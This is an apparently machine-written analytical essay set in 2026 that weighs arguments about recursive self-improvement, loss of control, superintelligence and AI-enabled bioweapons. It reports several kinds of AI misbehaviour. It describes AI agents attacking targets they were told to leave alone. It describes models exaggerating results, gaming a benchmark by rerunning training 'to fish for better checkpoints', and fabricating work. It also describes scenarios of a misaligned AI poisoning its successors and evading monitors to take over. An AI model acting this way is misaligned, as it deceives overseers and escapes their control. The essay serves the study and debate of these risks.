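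Ord finds a more gradual sequence plausible. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations of AI shrinks and the growth rate climbs. When that time can shrink no further, growth continues exponentially at a much faster rate, then levels off as the system approaches some limit. The limit could come from computer chips, from neural networks as a method, from a shortage of training data or from flaws in the system that started the process. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, although researchers sometimes assume that only those limits would end it.

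An observer in the middle of this process might not know how far it would go. If monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, progress would clearly be accelerating, but the curve might still have no vertical asymptote. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether it has one without strong assumptions about what comes later.

The asymptote may not matter much to people trying to keep control. Ord notes that self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster and then stayed at that speed. Each year would bring as much AI progress as a decade of human research, and few of the institutions that deal with AI could work ten times faster.

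### From speed to loss of control

Ord expects faster self-improvement to speed up the sources of danger more than the remedies. Safety research, discussion inside the company and society's efforts to understand what the systems can do would all have to keep pace. The argument is reasonable for remedies that depend on people meeting, arguing and agreeing. For technical safety research it is closer to an assumption, because AI may be able to do much of that work too. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.

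Another argument is that people would lose the ability to check the work even if they had time. Chan and colleagues expect that, as people do less of the research, they will have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the AI researcher Conitzer (2026) describes how this could happen while people remain formally in charge. AI might do all the research while people only supply hardware or approve each step. At some point, people might no longer understand the proposals but approve them anyway because the AI argues that the proposals are safe.

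Conitzer compares a person deciding whether to approve an AI's proposed successor to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has rated the defendant as high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will probably find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI about an even more capable successor. The comparison is persuasive about human habits, but it does not show that deferring would always be a mistake, because approving a trustworthy AI's proposals does no harm.

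The obvious response is to have AI systems check one another, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make this reliable. Some safety researchers would go further and have AI do the alignment research too. Conitzer welcomes some help with this research but sees a problem with automating all of it. Building the automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what they were preparing for. Conitzer thinks this would be better than nothing if self-improvement is going to happen regardless, but still calls it a desperate "Hail Mary".

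A misaligned system could also corrupt its successors. An AI that does AI research may write the training code for the next model, choose its data or judge its test results. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system could "poison" the next one, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. People who build each model have a chance to correct the faults of the last one, but in an automated loop a fault could pass from one generation to the next while each new system became better at concealing it. This makes misalignment more serious than it would be in a single chatbot. But the argument assumes that an early system has aims its developers do not want and can pass them on unnoticed. Neither paper estimates how likely this is.

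Rapid self-improvement would leave developers fewer chances to learn from problems, even without sabotage. They find many problems by releasing models of intermediate ability and seeing what goes wrong. If research ran ten times as fast and a company still released a model every four months, each release would contain more than three years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ord worries that society would then have no opportunity to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI before facing something much stronger. The company could avoid this by releasing models more often or pausing between them. But Ord also expects the leading system to pull further ahead of rivals only a few months behind, which could tempt a company not to pause.

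These arguments explain how control could weaken, but they do not establish that it would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if AI improves faster than that ability. Existing safeguards might still be sufficient as it widens, though, and the gap might already be too wide even if it has stopped growing. The argument that rapid improvement would lead to loss of control therefore assumes that current safeguards are only barely sufficient. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a sign of what can go wrong, and think that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that people would find hard to contain.

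It is hard to say what would happen after that. At an AI safety event Conitzer attended in October 2026, a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining very different futures. Some had in mind a stronger version of present AI that mostly stays inside computers. Others expected AI to run factories and robots but still reason in ways that people can follow. AI might also come to think in concepts that people cannot grasp, and asking them to guide it would then be like asking a dog which country its owner should move to. Conitzer knows of no clear framework for deciding between these futures, and argues that nobody can call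 self-improvement safe until there is one.

### The case for not building superintelligence

Some people conclude that nobody should build such systems, at least with anything like present methods. The best-known supporters of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who helped write MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability, and that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. It argues that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, so human extinction is the expected result of building it with current techniques, though a sufficiently aggressive political response could still prevent this.

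MIRI's argument that superintelligence would be deadly does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because it applies whether superintelligence takes three years to develop or thirty. Self-improvement makes the situation worse because it could produce superintelligence before anyone understands how to give it the right goals.

The claim that AI can exceed human ability has the most support. *The Problem* cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The claim about goals is also fairly plausible, since companies are deliberately building agents that pursue tasks over long periods. It is much less certain that the goals would be wrong and that the result would be deadly.

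An AI system with almost any goal might find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. This could bring it into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile aim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this reasoning but denies that every capable AI must therefore seek power, because an AI's behaviour also depends on its design and the constraints on it. People live in many places and conditions, and some could survive a disaster that destroyed most institutions. An argument for extinction must therefore also explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Evidence that an AI system can break out of a test environment supports an early step in the argument for extinction but gives little support to the later ones.

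In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how an AI might take over. As Conitzer recounts it, the AI gradually comes to think in concepts that people do not share, so safeguards can no longer detect its dangerous thoughts. It takes over through fairly mundane steps. The story identifies a real weakness in monitoring, but its plausibility does not establish how likely such a takeover is.

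*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. In this outcome, people survive, perhaps even in comfort, but lose their influence over the future. This could happen gradually, as governments and companies hand more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. Someone who found this unacceptable would have good reason to oppose superintelligence even if extinction seemed unlikely.

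Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their view. A year after their book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published an online essay, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that looked back on a period in which AI agents had started to hack companies. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

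### Warnings from inside the companies

People who build these systems have also begun to make parts of this case in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI researching how to train AI models. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, and that staff at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

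Coxon did not go as far as MIRI. He called the race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to launch, but he did not say people should never build superintelligence. He was hopeful that American laboratories could agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to withstand the pressure on the people who do it, though he did not dismiss it as fake.

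Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, agreed that developers have no reliable way to align these systems, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Marks wrote that they had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

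Hubinger's and Marks's statements about the state of alignment research are better evidence than the 10 per cent estimate, because they know what methods their company has and Hubinger was admitting to a failure in his own field. The estimate is a personal judgement, and there is no established method for checking it. Others in the field give similar figures. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The mean was between 15 and 20 per cent, because some researchers gave much higher numbers. The survey shows that the fear is common among experts, but they may all be relying on the same uncertain arguments.

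### Whether to stop alone

Hubinger and Coxon agree about much of the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. The usual reason for staying is that another company will build superintelligence anyway. Conitzer examines this reasoning with a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 but also causes expected damage to both developers.

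If each project causes damage of ¾ to both sides, a developer gains by starting whatever the other does. But if both start, each loses ½, and both would have been better off if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe the AI race. If the damage is 1½ instead, starting does a developer more harm than good, so it is better off holding back even if the other goes ahead. People who believe that self-improvement will probably kill everyone, including themselves, cannot easily justify pursuing it by calling the race a prisoner's dilemma.

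Developers have a better excuse if a second project would not add to the risk, perhaps because either every project of this kind would destroy humanity or none would. With expected damage of 1½, a developer whose rival has already started may as well join in. But if neither has started, neither has a reason to go first. Conitzer compares the developers to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both light candles because each expects the other to, and both would be safer if they stopped. Conitzer suspects that AI companies may be heading for the bad outcome out of habit, because they have always raced, and their earlier systems were weaker and carried less risk.

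The argument over what worried employees should do has continued since Coxon's resignation. One proposal, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), calls for them to leave immediately and explain their fears to governments and the media. The writer Scott Alexander opposes it. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) reports that Alexander wants to keep another option open, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and use the lead to make it safe. They would release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up.

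Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, claims only medium confidence in his view, but is very uncomfortable with this plan. He thinks it is in practice the same as a more openly nationalistic race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before anybody else does. Alexander's version at least reserves time for safety work, though how useful that time is depends on the speed of research. At ten times the usual pace, a company with a six-month lead would be five years ahead in AI progress, but its staff would still have only six months to work out whether the system was safe.

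## The view that AI puts biological weapons within more people's reach

On this view, AI could put biological weapons within more people's reach even if it stays under human control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supposes that researchers have solved alignment and that anyone can rent an AI with the abilities of a genius. Most customers would use it for ordinary purposes, but a few might use it to kill a great many people.

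### Ability and motive

Amodei argues that killing on this scale takes both ability and motive, and that very few people have had both. He takes the idea from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years earlier that new technologies would give individuals extreme destructive power. Someone who could deliberately start an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. A violent loner may want to, but usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei therefore suspects that people with either the ability or the motive are less likely than average to have the other.

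Exceptions include the mathematician and serial bomber Theodore Kaczynski, who avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with a chemical weapon in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But neither used a contagious disease because, according to Amodei, even they could not make or obtain one.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection comes from few people being able to make a biological weapon. Suppose that 10,000 people in the world could make one, and that one person in a million would want to use it. If ability and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. If AI gave the ability to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100. If people with the ability were less likely than others to have the motive, the first figure would be even lower. AI would also weaken that correlation, because people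 could gain the ability without the long training that few violent people complete.

Amodei worries more about AI systems giving patient, interactive help over weeks or months than about the facts they can recite. He compares this to technical support, where an expert stays with somebody who knows little about computers until they have fixed a complicated problem. When sceptics objected in 2023 that all the necessary information was already on Google, he answered that a search engine had never supplied the practical know-how. By January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process.

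### What novices could do and what experts could do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI may lower the barriers for people with little training and may also raise the "ceiling of harm", the worst that skilled people could do. These are separate claims that people often confuse, and they can be called the novice claim and the expert claim. They correspond roughly to the lower and higher biological thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

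The claim that AI could help novices develop biological weapons requires only that AI reduce the expertise people need to use what biologists already know. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) defended a strong version of this claim. They concluded that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They were judging the guidance, which a novice might still be unable to follow.

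The expert claim depends on AI extending what skilled people can do. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, made the case for it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Engineers have made materials much stronger than any in nature, and Moulange sees no reason why natural diseases should be the worst possible either. He is concerned that AI could help even a state like Russia make something worse than the world has seen. The comparison with materials makes it plausible that worse diseases are possible, but it gives little indication of how much AI would help anyone make them.

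Amodei's argument about ability and motive supports the novice claim much better than the expert claim. A large state can already hire trained biologists, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme without AI. According to CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, states have held back mainly because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and it considered large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term. For experts and states, the concern is therefore more about how much damage an attack could do than about how many of them could attack. Amodei also worries that advances in biology could remove some of the practical drawbacks that now deter attackers, giving people with the ability a new motive.

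A smaller state with few trained scientists might gain from AI much as a novice would, but it would also have more money and its own laboratories.

### Chatbots, design models and agents

The two claims originally concerned different kinds of AI. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from biological design tools. Language models are trained on text, so they can explain, advise and answer follow-up questions. Biological design tools are trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, and may predict the effects of changing an organism or propose new designs. Sandbrink expected language models to give more people access to existing abilities, and design tools to extend what was possible. The table simplifies the combinations.

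| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Only a few people can cause harm on a large scale | More people can do what those few can do now |
| With design tools | The few can do more harm than before | More people can do this greater harm |

Design models used to offer little to a novice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users often have to know both biology and computing, choose the right model for a task and interpret technical results. A chatbot could explain some of this, but the user still had to choose the model and interpret its results.

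Agents have changed that, because a user can describe a goal in plain language and leave the agent to operate the specialised model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 2026) argues that this blurs Sandbrink's division, since agents "raise the floor" by letting less experienced people use design models and "raise the ceiling" by letting experts generate and test far more designs than they could by hand. The Forum cites early tests in which agents could choose and operate several biological tools, but it does not expect agents to coordinate a whole research project until the near future.

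Agents might also help people build new design models, because much of that work is programming. How much they help depends on whether programming is what holds the field back. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices. The public database it learned from had cost about $12 billion and taken decades to assemble. If the most dangerous abilities depend on data that nobody has collected, or that its owners keep private, better programming will help much less. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are uncertain, and the answer probably varies by biological problem.

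This is an important limit on the claim about experts. It applies less to the claim about novices, because a novice can do harm with abilities that already exist.

### Five cases of suspected misuse

Until 2026, discussion of these risks relied mostly on tests and scenarios. In September that year, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the users as working scientists, several with links to state institutions or state-funded research. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, and it withheld their countries and institutions because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

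Anthropic banned the users' accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In one case it also passed its findings to government authorities and other AI companies, but the operator of the service involved regained access within days.

It is difficult to work out what the users intended, because research towards a vaccine can look very much like research towards a weapon. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who called it an "incredibly nuanced situation" in which nobody announces a plan to kill everyone. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

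The headline of Engadget's article goes further than Anthropic did. The five cases show that scientists at institutions Anthropic considers worrying want to use its models, and that some of them go to considerable trouble to do so. They do not show that anyone was making a weapon. They also do not directly support the claim about novices, because all the users were already scientists.

These cases bear more on the expert claim, but the amount of help varied widely. In one, Anthropic judged that an older, weaker model had given mainly clerical assistance. In others, Claude's contribution came closer to real research. Anthropic also wrote that its 2025 models had tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. This is a reason for caution, but it does not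 mean Anthropic has found that its current models can give such help.

To put the cases in context, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, and did not regard its findings as evidence of an imminent biological threat. It mainly concluded that filters alone can't reliably distinguish good intentions from bad ones in advanced biology, so companies should offer their models' strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

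### Viruses that AI helped to design

The evidence about design models comes from openly published science. In August 2026 a team led by Stanford University reported that it had used AI to design complete viruses, some of which worked when the researchers built them. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) called this the first use of AI to create an organism never seen in nature. The researchers hope such work will lead to medical advances, perhaps including treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

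These viruses infect only bacteria and pose no danger to people. Scientific American reported that they are more than 90 per cent similar to existing viruses of the same kind, and that the model used to design them had not been trained on data from viruses that infect plants or animals. It also said that these precautions were largely voluntary.

The result matters because some of the designs worked in living cells, where a design that looks plausible on a computer may do nothing. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article by two engineers in vaccine manufacturing and public health security, concludes that AI can already help design complete, functional viral genomes, but that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The study is also evidence about what experts can do with AI. A novice with the same software would have lacked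 the skills of the team that chose the problem, directed the models and did the laboratory work.

### How close the danger is

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon now, or will within two to three years. They thought AI would mainly lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The survey is good evidence of how seriously security officials and analysts take the problem, but the 70 per cent includes both people who see a danger today and people who only expect one.

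Scenarios are weaker evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, ran an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which a fictional extremist group used AI to create a new virus that killed 60 million people. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* presents the scenario as a plausible near-term risk. Such an exercise can show how badly governments would respond, but it assumes that the group succeeds.

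RAND published a plan for defending against such attacks in August 2026. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast, but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This sounds less alarming than what Brent and McKelvey wrote for RAND a year earlier, although a model could give useful guidance without crossing most of the thresholds Guerra had in mind. Guerra's judgement is also compatible with the companies' partly precautionary decisions to treat their latest models as having reached the lower biological level.

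Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building defences before an attack demonstrates the danger. Others fear that the barrier to making biological weapons could fall suddenly. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports one safety expert's warning of a "'Mythos' moment" for biology, a reference to how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds flaws in software.

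### What an attack would require

AI can bring about an attack that would not otherwise have happened only if someone wants to carry it out, the AI gives them help they could not easily get elsewhere, they succeed in the physical work, and the safeguards fail to stop them. The case is only as strong as the least likely of these conditions. If AI doubles or triples the chance of success, as Amodei thought possible on the basis of Anthropic's tests in mid-2025, an attempt that had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding would still have only two or three in 10,000. How worrying that is depends on how many people try and how often.

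Amodei thinks the best reason for doubt is that people may not want to carry out a biological attack, a point he thinks critics rarely raise. Such an attack could infect the attacker, and it does not fit the military fantasies that appeal to many violent people. It might also require months of patience, even with an AI's help. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that an attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches. For almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

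This explains why most terrorists have chosen other weapons, but it applies less to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. CNAS points to a worrying history of attempts by lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups. Amodei notes that ideological terrorists will put great effort into a plan, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that small chances add up across millions of people and several years. A risk of 1 per cent a year, for instance, comes to about 18 per cent over twenty years.

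The physical work is probably the greatest obstacle for a novice. The engineers writing for Gavi stress that a digital design is several steps away from a real threat, and that someone could intervene at each step. Critics doubt that advice on a screen can replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. The Frontier Model Forum thinks this obstacle could shrink as laboratories become more automated. It also thinks harmful work may become harder to detect or interrupt if AI agents do more of it without supervision.

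Amodei concedes that people can get around any model's built-in safeguards, so Anthropic adds separate filters that look for dangerous biological content. On some models, these make up nearly 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Not every company has such filters, and when Amodei wrote in January 2026, no law required a company to keep them. Companies that compete on price have a reason to drop them, and one careless company could undo much of the others' work. Developers cannot enforce such filters on open-weight models that users run themselves.

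Experts and states would face fewer of these obstacles. A state programme has its own laboratories and trained staff, and could run its own AI without an outside company's filters. Its use of AI to make a more harmful weapon would depend mainly on whether its leaders wanted one and whether the AI could add to what their scientists already knew.

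## The view that both dangers are overstated

Most sceptics accept that AI is useful and can do harm, but they argue that the steps from a very capable AI to a catastrophe are slower and harder than others have warned. They doubt that AI will soon take over original research, that society can change as fast as software, or that good advice would be enough for an attacker to do the physical work of making a weapon. Some also distrust the people giving the warnings.

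### People and institutions as a brake

The phrase "normal technology", which OpenAI used in 2025, comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April of that year, they objected to treating AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own. They were not predicting that AI would matter little, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

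Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between its abilities and their effects. In their view, company leaders who expect a century of progress within a few years take AI's potential seriously but tend to ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing professions and rules are good at spotting obstacles but may end up protecting them for their own sake.

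Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. They want to ask how regulators could make clinical trials faster, whereas many people end the discussion once they have noted that trials take years.

This is a good argument against forecasts that AI will transform the whole economy within a year or two, but it is less reassuring about the two dangers. The software loop that Chan and colleagues describe runs inside one company, on computers it already has, so slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not hold it back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for any institution to adopt them either. In biology, slow institutions would also delay vaccines.

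The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) makes a broader objection in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, human managers will no longer be a bottleneck. The blogger has not yet heard a reason why any human ability should be beyond AI. This shifts some of the burden of proof to the sceptics, but it does not show how long AI will take to acquire the remaining abilities.

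Kapoor and colleagues are only partly sceptical, because they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want progress towards it measured regularly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on alignment alone. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

### Whether AI can do open-ended research

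They argue more directly against imminent runaway self-improvement when they say they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. A computer can measure whether a change makes a program faster, but it can't so easily judge whether a research question is worth asking, what evidence would settle it, or when to give up and start again. If AI research depends on such judgements and only people can make them, people will continue to limit the speed of that research.

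The main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that chatbots adopt, and the other how to detect that a model's data has changed. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not have looked up the answers. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the papers it wrote.

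They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own, but they discarded those ideas after small, weak tests. In the chatbot project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Reviews by other AI systems found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

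Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered only two questions, that the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused the original ones. The team also concedes that AI progress may not need this kind of research, since a company might get a long way by letting agents improve one measurable thing after another.

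Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested something closer to that. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. The best method, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved at most 35 per cent of the human method's gains, and 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Both models tested exaggerated their success. Anthropic's Fable 5 repeated almost identical training runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so that chance would improve its score.

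Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match it fully. This complicates the idea of a chasm, because carrying out a known method should be the easier, more checkable part of research. OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. Its agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks lasting several hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

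Evidence from science outside AI also supports the sceptics. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to papers from fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions for success. None of the agents' 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents had not done or numbers that contradicted the records.

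The best reply to this view is that the missing skills are improving fast. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate agent did the coding. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). On this measure, leading models have doubled their ability about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores show no such acceleration, so the trend depends heavily on the measure used.

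Sherburn gave the models the problem to work on, so the test did not measure how well they choose problems. Much of the remaining gap may lie in that choice. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

The sceptics are right that AI cannot yet run AI research without people. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, which fits their view. But the evidence does not show that this will remain true. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" even though they found the current results underwhelming. A company could also get a large speed-up if a few people chose the questions for a very large number of agents and could keep up with the results.

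### A harder scepticism, one year on

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made a less compromising case in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). El Louadi argued that sixty years after Good's paper there was still no sign of an intelligence explosion, of AI with strategic awareness, or of misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to fix. Several of the paper's factual premises hold up poorly a year later.

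El Louadi's claim that AI had never improved itself in a sustained, autonomous way is still correct as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Lehane said much the same for OpenAI in September 2026. But El Louadi also endorsed the view that people controlled the relevant choices "at every stage" of development, which is much harder to defend now. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. In November, *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) described a test in which agents received up to $200 per task to spend on data and computing. The stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more money to spend. In 28 per cent of attempts, agents trained new parts for an existing model or a whole new model. People still set the tasks, so this was not the full loop of self-improvement, but the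 agents made many of the decisions along the way.

The premise that people made every major breakthrough in AI design has held up better. El Louadi wrote that no leading model had proposed, tested and introduced a fundamentally new design, and Owen and Bye's results suggest that doing so was still difficult in October 2026. But it would be rash to call this a permanent limit. Hall and Myers point out that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable pace.

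El Louadi also pointed to diminishing returns. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. This argument was weak even in 2025, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink near the top. A model that goes from 50 to 66.1 per cent eliminates about a third of its errors, as does one that goes from 90 to 93.6.

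Rising costs do not rule out an intelligence explosion either. In the growth model described earlier, research still accelerates as ideas get steadily harder to find, provided AI supplies enough extra researchers. El Louadi's figures come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they show how hard the problems were becoming but not what would happen once advances in AI could also enlarge the research workforce. The paper's other main evidence, the smooth relationship between computing power and performance, is similarly limited because it shows only how much performance a given amount of computing produces. That relationship might not change if AI started finding the improvements instead of people.

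The paper's table of risks listed misalignment as "None observed", but the attack on Hugging Face has made that too simple. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likens the agents to a fanatically devoted group, attacking targets they had been told to leave alone. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, sees only an agent doing a cybersecurity task in a badly secured test environment. Gomez may be right about the cause, but exceeding instructions is still a form of misalignment, even when poor security allows it. The attack was far from lethal, so El Louadi's strongest wording still holds.

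The paper also cited lagging revenues as a sign that excitement about superintelligence rested on a financial bubble. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. OpenAI still makes large losses, so investors may turn out to have paid too much, but a company that is a poor investment can still build something dangerous.

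Even where the record is as empty as El Louadi described, it is weaker evidence than it seems. Good predicted an explosion only once machines could design better machines than people can. For most of the past sixty years, computers could not do anything like that, so both his supporters and his critics would have expected no explosion. The tests of the past year are much more informative because AI systems are only now attempting this work.

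### Tacit knowledge and physical work

Sceptics of the biological danger mainly argue that a weapon has to exist in the physical world. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologists Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou accept that AI makes knowledge easier to get and speeds up some research. But they point out that these advances build on physical work with real organisms, which they expect to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, thinks people who equate a virus on a computer with a real one are either ignorant or lying to get attention, according to 凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting.

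According to the tacit knowledge argument, good instructions may not be enough, because much of what skilled people know comes from practice and can be hard to put into words. Someone can read everything about playing the violin and still play badly. On this view, even an AI trained on every published paper lacks the knowledge that nobody wrote down, and a novice who follows its advice will fail without understanding why. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant advantage, is consistent with this.

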